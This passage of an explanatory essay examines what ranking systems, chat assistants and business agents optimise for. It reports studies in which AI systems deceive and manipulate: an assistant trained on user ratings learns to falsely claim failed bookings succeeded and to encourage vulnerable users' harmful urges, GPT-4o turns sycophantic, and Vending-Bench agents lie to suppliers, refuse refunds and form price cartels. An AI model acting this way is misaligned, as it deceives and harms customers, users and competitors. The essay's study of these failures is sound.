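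Publishers and politicians adapted to the weights. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One successful BuzzFeed post, about things that almost all white people are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In an internal report of April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent.

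Reactions caused a similar problem. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook valued a reaction at five likes because it suggested that a post had made a greater emotional impression. A staff member had warned that favouring controversial posts could bring in more spam and abuse. According to Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*, a repost of a Washington Post article, the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Some people also clicked the angry face to show that they disliked a post, as Zuckerberg had once suggested, and the ranker then favoured similar posts in their feeds.

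Facebook changed the formula in stages. In spring 2020 it reduced the role of "downstream MSI" for civic and health posts. This part of the formula raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests had shown that reducing its role limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

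Facebook also cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. In the example, the attack on the politician would still rank first after this change. If five in six of its reactions are angry, its score falls only from 1.25 to 1.00, because most of its points come from comments. Lowering the comment weight from 30 to 10 would not be enough by itself either, but the two changes together would put the attack last.

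Facebook denied that its ranking was the source of the world's divisions, and a spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that a separate team worked to limit the damage.

The leaked evidence doesn't show how much damage the change did. BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had his own reasons to complain, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own insults. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, but the clashes alone could explain the rise. The most telling evidence comes from Facebook's own researchers, who had the best data and no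 obvious reason to exaggerate. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices.

### Two defences of engagement

One defence of an engagement target is that people click on what they want, so a feed that maximises clicks gives them what they want. On this defence, engagement is a proxy for users' wishes, so evidence that engagement differs from what users want counts against the defence.

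A company can also defend engagement as its own goal. Facebook made nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020 by selling its users' attention to advertisers. If the aim is to sell attention, a feed that holds people's attention serves that aim even if they later regret the time they spent. Evidence of regret matters to such a company only if regretful users leave.

Zuckerberg presented MSI as a better measure of what is good for people, but Stepanov's memo suggests that by 2020 Zuckerberg would not give up much MSI to reduce false and divisive posts. The memo is consistent with him still believing that MSI tracked well-being, but also with MSI having become a goal in its own right.

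### Potato chips and salad

The first defence assumes that people's behaviour reveals their preferences. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question this assumption with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would be fine if it had held salad.

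The three researchers, who also proved the theorem about risk scores, turn the example into a model of someone scrolling through a feed. An impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2" share control of her decisions. Each item has a probability p of appealing to system 1, and if it does, she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay.

System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and nothing afterwards. After each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. System 2 therefore wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. When it has had enough, system 1 adds another p/(1 − p) on average, because each item has a probability p of leading straight to the next. This gives

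expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

With v = 2 and W = 1, the results for different kinds of content are:

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 21 | 19 |
| Harder to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.95 | 0.9 | 29 | −9 |

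A company that measures only visit length will count both the second and third rows as large improvements on the first, although the user is much better off in one and much worse off in the other. A randomised experiment on visit length would not distinguish the two, because visits really do get longer in both.

The outcome in the last row cannot persist, because in the model system 2 also decides whether to visit at all. It foresees that a visit will leave the user worse off, so the user stays away. As content becomes harder to stop consuming, engagement climbs to about 20 items a visit and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

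The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so its only mistake is in how it measures their happiness. The researchers suggest that even a small amount of data other than engagement could help it distinguish content that users value from content they consume on impulse. They also note that features such as autoplay have different effects on different content, so banning them everywhere would be too crude.

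System 2's preferences may not be the real ones. Someone who enjoys two hours of silly videos and then feels guilty may be wrong to feel guilty. The researchers adopt system 2's perspective without claiming to prove it right, and that choice is itself a value judgement. The model also cannot show how common the case in the third row is. Finding out requires asking people about the posts they actually see.

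### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Around that time, Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, to separate the effect of the ranking from that of people's choices about whom to follow.

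Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. They judged the emotions and political leaning of each one, and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
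| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how much tweets typically differ from one another. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations means the average ranked tweet was more partisan than about 59 per cent of the recent ones.

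The last two rows are the most relevant to the first defence of engagement. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the ranker's selection, so engagement was some evidence of what they wanted, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the ranker, so it was holding their attention partly with political tweets they said they would rather not see.

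Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all the reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same. Readers also did not view their opponents any more favourably than after reading the engagement feed.

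Asking people what they want fixed one problem but may have made another worse, because the new feed tended to confirm what readers already believed. The researchers found they could avoid this by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. That rule adds a second aim, less hostility, to the aim of giving people what they ask for.

The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets, and the engagement ranker had picked half of them. With more tweets available, people might have chosen civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last.

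### Experiments that changed the feed

In the autumn of 2024, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared what X promotes with its users' general values, such as tradition, caring for others or personal freedom (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). They asked 715 American users to rate the importance of 19 values and used a language model to detect the same values in posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings of the values matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 between their own values and those X's ranking algorithm promoted. For Democrats, the second correlation was −0.23.

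Replies may explain the gap. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they often replied to argue. X's formula gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a Democrat who argues with conservative posts could be shown more of them. Epstein and colleagues present this only as a possible mechanism, because they could analyse just 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. In a second study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, so the mismatch may mainly affect Democrats.

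There is only weak evidence that turning the ranker off solves the problem. Researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave people on both platforms chronological feeds around the 2020 election and found no effect on polarisation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions, but people who switched away from it did not move back. Nature Asia adds that those on the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. Neither switch significantly changed how much people disliked the other party's supporters (affective polarisation).

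Re-ranking has had more success than switching off. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model identified posts that expressed several antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, and a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. On a 0 to 100 scale of warmth towards the other party, people who saw fewer of these posts scored 2.1 points higher than the comparison group, and people who saw more scored 2.5 points lower.

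The researchers found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect was probably small. But the repost rate was more than a third lower among people who saw fewer hostile posts (0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent in the comparison group). Although this difference could be due to chance, a company would want a larger experiment before assuming that showing fewer hostile posts doesn't reduce engagement.

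A much larger experiment began in September 2024. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election, with 9,386 people. Some of the rankers promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts. One of these also moved insults and moral outrage down the feed, and another ranker added news from credible outlets with varied politics. Taken together, the rankers had these effects:

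- Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees.
- Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X.
- People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations.
- Well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

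The fall in polarisation is small and somewhat uncertain. The team registered ten outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive if nothing has any effect. But most of the five rankers specifically targeted polarisation, and the estimates for all five were in the same direction. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so a change by the platform itself could have a larger effect.

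Stray and colleagues conclude from the result for X that a platform is not always on the Pareto frontier between what is good for society and what is good for business. If so, X could make some improvements without giving up any engagement. However, time spent on desktop is only part of what matters to a business. The ranker that added news reduced polarisation the most, by 0.044 standard deviations, but it also made users' reported experiences worse, by 0.068.

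### Assistants trained on users' ratings

Developers of chat assistants combine measures much as feed rankers do. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several answers to a prompt, various reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their weights shape the assistant's behaviour.

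On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

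The company believes that the changes, taken together, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose someone asks about a rash plan to leave a job. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the honest answer has the higher total score as long as approval has a weight below 0.5. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, although neither signal has changed.

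OpenAI's pre-release checks mostly looked good. In an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later said this was the wrong decision. The A/B test was hardly an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem.

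A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On this account, the ratings are a poor proxy because flattery may please people today and let them down later. In a comment collected in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe went further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and because it had made several changes at once, outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

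An experiment from the previous year had isolated the effect of ratings, though only with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs up or down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained Llama on these ratings.

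In one setting, users asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of travelling. In another, users described harmful urges, such as wanting to take drugs again, and approved of answers that encouraged those urges. The assistant learned to give such answers within a few rounds of training.

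Most real users would not reward such answers, so the researchers also tried a mixed population. Even when only 2 per cent of users responded well to harmful encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them from hints in their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 2 per cent of them would be 10 million.

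Averages can hide this kind of problem. Suppose honest answers please 70 per cent of users. If a system manipulates only the vulnerable 2 per cent, and pleases 95 per cent of them, average approval rises to 70.5 per cent. An A/B test that compared averages would record a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both methods helped in some settings, but the filter sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Real users are probably harder to read than the simulated ones, because the researchers wrote signs of gullibility or independence into the simulated users' descriptions. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not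 how often this happens in commercial products.

### What developers say about engagement

OpenAI later said, in its August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, that it does not measure success by attention and cares more about whether people have done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It said it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. In January 2026, when it announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States, it promised that they would not influence the answers and said that it does not optimise for time spent.

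Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that its assistant Claude would remain ad-free. It argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic benefits commercially from this contrast, but that does not determine whether its argument is correct.

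These statements leave much open. Return visits are also a form of engagement. In the model of chips and salad, people return both to services that benefit them and to services they find hard to stop using, as long as a visit is worth something to them. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that an internal OpenAI memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

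A company can also optimise for engagement without training a model on it. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things it compares in A/B tests before a release. If a company builds five versions of an assistant and releases the one that people return to most often, it has optimised for return visits, though it could still truthfully say that it does not train for engagement.

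Outsiders can check some of this. They can ask an assistant the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare the answers, or count how often it praises bad ideas or ends with an invitation to keep talking. With feeds, researchers have used browser extensions to compare a ranked feed with the posts it draws on, and they know about the 27-fold weight on replies because Twitter published part of its code in 2023. But outsiders cannot see the weights on an assistant's reward signals or the figures that decided which version a company released. Tests of an assistant's answers could also miss behaviour that depends on a user's history, particularly if it affects only a few people.

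### Better proxies and different goals

If a developer could measure exactly what each user would want after calm reflection, and optimised for that instead of engagement, many of the harms would disappear. The feed would no longer show people more of whatever drew an angry reply, and people would stop scrolling when they'd had enough. Lying about a booking would not improve an assistant's score, because the traveller would disapprove once she reached the airport. Most people would probably also prefer honest advice about leaving a job to flattery they later regretted.

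Developers can already do some of this by asking people about individual posts or collecting ratings some time after a conversation. The company might benefit too. At a workshop cited by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help keep users.

Other harms would remain even if a system measured perfectly what users want. Some people want to read attacks on their political opponents and would still want to after thinking about it. The Polish party's turn to negative posts affected everyone who had to live with the resulting politics, including people who had never opened Facebook. A ranker that served each user's wishes perfectly would not account for these effects unless users happened to care about them. A user might also sincerely and steadily want an assistant's help in harming himself, and measuring his wishes better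 would only make the assistant more likely to help.

A better proxy also doesn't help if a company wants engagement for its own sake. Such a company would use surveys only while doing so kept people coming back. Outsiders can tell whether a company is like this only when the two aims conflict, as they did when Stepanov took her proposal to Zuckerberg.

Even a company with no interest in engagement has to choose a goal. The ranker that added news to people's feeds made them slightly less hostile to the other party but slightly less happy with their feeds. A company that aimed only to satisfy its users would remove the news, however well it measured their satisfaction. A company would keep the news only if it thought reducing hostility between parties was worth making its users slightly less satisfied.

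## AI systems given a revenue or profit target

Everyone knows that a company's owners want profit, so a company that gives an AI system a profit target doesn't have to claim that its customers want it too. Critics therefore have less to say about whether the target is a bad proxy. They ask why the owners' profit is worth maximising, and what an AI system might do to increase it.

### Why managers should aim at profit

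The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of maximising profit in a 1970 magazine article, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. He argued that a manager is an employee of the company's owners. If she spends their money on a social cause they did not choose, she is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the tax, though nobody elected her to do either. Owners who care about the cause can give their own money to it.

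This argument rests on property rights and a view about who may impose taxes. On Friedman's account, a manager should pursue profit because the owners want it, so profit need not be good in itself. He noted that people sometimes set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and that its manager should then aim to provide the service.

Friedman also said that managers should obey the law, respect ethical custom and compete openly "without deception or fraud". These limits can reduce profit, because they rule out even frauds that would be profitable and never discovered.

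Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that owners often want more than money. They accepted Friedman's advice that owners should donate their own money when the company is no better placed than they are to do good. But sometimes a company makes its profit by causing the harm its owners would donate to repair. Suppose the delivery firm saves $40,000 a year by running old diesel vans, and cleaning up their pollution would cost $100,000. Donating all $40,000 would pay for less than half of the clean-up. Owners who care enough about the pollution will prefer the firm to buy cleaner vans and earn less. Hart and Zingales suggested letting shareholders vote on such choices.

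Both sides think managers should serve the owners, but they disagree about what owners want. Jensen defended a single objective by appealing to the welfare of society. None of them argues that managers should aim at profit because doing so produces the most profit.

Friedman's target also includes obeying the law, following custom and competing honestly, which "maximise profit" leaves out. A human manager usually knows about these limits without reading them in her contract. Someone who types only the two-word goal into an AI system is relying on the system to supply them.

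### Unethical options in a large search

A manager who compares four schedules will probably never see one that depends on bribing an inspector, and if she does, she will reject it without being told to. A program that compares ten thousand schedules may find several, and it will choose one of them if that schedule scores highest and no rule excludes it.

In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) calculated how this risk grows with the size of the search. They imagine an AI system that picks the strategy with the highest estimated return, adjusted for risk. A small share of the strategies, η, is unethical in the economic sense that courts, regulators or customers might impose a penalty, such as a fine or a boycott, if they found out. The system's estimates leave this penalty out.

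Another assumption is that ethical and unethical strategies would be equally good on average if the estimates included the penalties. Without the penalties, the unethical strategies look better than they are, and their average estimated return is higher by Δ. If the penalties vary, the standard deviation of their estimated returns is also larger, by a factor of 1 + γ.

Small advantages of this kind matter a lot because an optimiser picks only the top strategy. Beale and colleagues simulated searches over 10,000 strategies, 1,000 of them unethical, and counted how often an unethical one came first. They ran the simulations with returns that follow a normal bell curve and with returns that have somewhat fatter tails, which make extreme results more common.

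| Advantage of the unethical strategies | Unethical winner, normal returns | Unethical winner, fatter tails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 41% | 20% |
| Standard deviation 20% larger | 54% | 34% |
| Both | 87% | 50% |

An average difference of 0.5 is about half a standard deviation here. If returns are normally distributed and there are only ten strategies, one of them unethical, the two advantages together would put the unethical one first about 23 per cent of the time. The larger search raises the figure to 87 per cent, although one in ten strategies is still unethical.

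Under normal returns, the probability of an unethical choice approaches certainty as the number of strategies grows. With fat tails it may stop well short of that. For one common family of fat-tailed distributions, the odds of an unethical choice end up multiplied by

(1 + γ)^ν

where a smaller ν means fatter tails. If ν is 7 and the standard deviation is 5 per cent larger, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.4, so a tenth of the strategies would produce about 14 per cent of the winners. If the standard deviation is 50 per cent larger, the factor is 17 and the figure is about 65 per cent. The average advantage Δ makes no difference in the limit, because the winner is then such an extreme outlier that a small head start is irrelevant.

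The result depends on the assumption that unethical strategies look more profitable. That is plausible in the kind of case Beale and colleagues consider, where an insurer charges people more if they seem unlikely to shop around. It is less plausible where customers quickly notice bad treatment and leave. If the profit estimates already reflect those lost sales, an unethical strategy may look worse than an ethical one, and a stronger search will then avoid it more reliably. Near-duplicate strategies also weaken the effect, since a thousand slight variations on one strategy don't give the optimiser a thousand separate chances to find an outlier.

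A company could correct the estimates by including the expected penalty, but this may not deter the conduct. Suppose that overcharging confused customers would bring in $100,000, with a 10 per cent chance of discovery and a fine of $500,000. The expected fine is $50,000, so an optimiser that includes it in its estimates will still overcharge. It would stop only if the fine were above $1 million. The model's definition also doesn't count a harmful strategy as unethical if nobody will ever punish it. A company that objects to such strategies because they are harmful has to exclude them, however much they would earn.

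Beale and colleagues recommend building this kind of exclusion into the search and suggest that auditors inspect the highest-scoring strategies first. In the simulation with both advantages and normal returns, about 77 of the top 200 strategies were unethical, whereas a random sample of 200 would contain about 20.

### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Price-fixing is a good test of what a profit target can do by itself, because even very simple programs have learned something like it. The best-known experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, 2020), simulated a market in which each firm used a program to set its price in each round. The programs could not communicate, and their instructions contained no words.

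Each program kept a table of estimates, Q(s, p), of how much it would earn in the long run by charging price p when the prices in the last round were s. After each round it updated the entry it had just used:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here π is the profit from the round, and max Q(s′, p′) is the highest estimate for the situation that followed. The number α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. This method is called Q-learning. At first the programs tried prices largely at random, and later they mostly chose the price with the highest estimate.

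Prices usually settled well above the competitive level, at which neither firm can gain in a single round by changing its price. The programs typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and both prices rose again over the following rounds.

A small example shows why this pays. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a round at a high price and 6 at a low one, and that a firm which undercuts its rival earns 14 in that round. If the rival answers with low prices for the next two rounds, the firm that undercut earns 14 + 6 + 6 = 26 over three rounds instead of 30. With future profits discounted by δ, keeping the price high is better when

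δ + δ² > 1

or when δ is above about 0.62. A program that cares only about the current round would take the 14.

The experiment fits this reasoning. When Calvano and his colleagues made the programs give less weight to the future, profits fell towards the competitive level. The high prices therefore came from the target, together with the programs' ability to observe and remember each other's prices. Neither the wording of an instruction nor training text about cartels could have suggested them. But the market was artificially stable, and learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, too many for a real shop. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of such prices depends on timing and on what the programs can observe.

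Language models may need less time, because they start with general knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Within a few hundred rounds, prices were above the competitive level.

The researchers also tested two versions of the agent's instructions. One warned the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the other reminded it that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and prices were higher under the first. A person could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

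Firms run by language models can coordinate on more than prices. *Institutional AI* describes earlier experiments in which such firms divided a market by specialising in different products, although they could not communicate directly.

### Running a vending machine for a year

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether language models could run a whole business, a simulated vending machine, without losing track of what they were doing. Early models often failed. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock the machine before its orders had arrived. After about 18 simulated days, it wrote to imaginary executives about a "critical business failure" and announced the business was closing.

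Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later made it harder and gave it a clearer goal. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs the business for one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, orders stock by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. Andon Labs tells the model that its "primary goal" is to maximise profit and its bank balance, and that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance". Readers of the company's reports have also pointed to an instruction to "do whatever it takes". In the arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, but each still gets its own score.

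Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the results of those three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, with those of earlier models. The balances are averages from the single-player version.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
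| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, and proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its written reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to charge $1.00. The supplier refused, but the model told a new supplier that $1.00 was its current price, and the new supplier matched it. Another time, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's price list.

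An arena series with Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) produced price-fixing as well as lies. Inc. Russia reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so Opus also cut its price to $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the test's management and demanded that it punish Opus. Management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

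According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 such truces across all its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. It noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors. Across its six arena games, it paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds.

### How much of this comes from the target

The five models in the table had the same target and worked in nearly the same simulation, so the differences in their behaviour must come largely from the models themselves. The model that behaved honestly also earned the most. In an earlier round, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who received a faulty item, while Claude Opus 4.7 refunded none, and GPT-5.5 still won in the arena.

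Dishonesty did sometimes save money in individual deals. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got 40 per cent off by falsely telling a supplier that it ordered exclusively from them. At the end of the year it listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies. But most of the money in Vending-Bench seems to come from ordinary competence. Andon Labs found that the best models worked steadily all year and were good at finding cheap stock. Many models struggle even with these basics. In *AutoVend* (2026), a later test with several machines to restock, four of five language-model agents did worse than a simple set of inventory rules.

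Differences between successive models also suggest that developers' training influences misconduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception that earlier Claude models had shown, though Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels and earned less than its predecessor. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier behaviour. In a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also earned less than Opus 4.7, so misconduct does not guarantee profit.

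The most striking change is that Opus 5 took part in cartels in every arena game, while Opus 5.5 never did. The comparison is imperfect because Opus 5 played against a rival that proposed cartels, whereas neither of Opus 5.5's rivals colluded. But Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it, so it didn't merely lack the opportunity. This restraint can't explain its lower balance in the single-player version, which has no rivals to collude with.

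These comparisons don't show that the target is harmless, because every model had it. Measuring its effect would require testing one model with different goals, such as maximising profit, maximising profit while telling the truth, or earning $5,000 and then stopping. The phrase "do whatever it takes" also makes the results harder to interpret. Some readers think a model that lies after reading it is only doing as it was told. Others answer that most people who heard it from an employer would still not invent quotes or keep a customer's refund. Employers who use the phrase usually take for granted the limits that Friedman wrote down.

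The models often identified their setting as a simulation, which gives them an excuse a shopkeeper doesn't have. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered passing off a price agreement as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculated that the model avoids whatever is easiest to detect. Its training data may also have contained far more text condemning insurance fraud than text condemning a friendly email about prices.

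Suspicion can also make a model timid. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2's year in the test. The model recalled details from the benchmark's own paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and took customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, accepts that the models knew about the simulation but doesn't think this is a reason to dismiss the results. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, and that nobody has yet shown that these models can.

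### A shop that gave things away

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to the instructions quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model's task was "to generate profits" by stocking products people would buy, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The customers were Anthropic employees, who sent requests by chat message and often tried to make the model misbehave.

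The shop lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, others wanted one too, and the model sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It handed out discount codes to people who argued for them and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were about 99 per cent of its customers. When someone pointed this out, the model announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

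Some of the losses came from incompetence. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind. But incompetence doesn't explain why it so often agreed when people asked for lower prices. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. If so, a habit from training that the instructions didn't mention had more influence than the profit target they set.

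The model's refusals are better examples of putting other people's interests ahead of profit than its giveaways are. Giving a customer a tungsten cube because he asked nicely doesn't involve weighing his interests against the owner's. The model also turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, though the published part of its instructions had no rule against them.

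In a second phase, Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, to put more pressure on it to perform. Anthropic also switched to the newer models Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added better tools. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Learn Anthropic, an unofficial summary, says the manager approved eight requests for refunds or credit for every one it denied, so it seems to have shared some of the shopkeeper's leniency.

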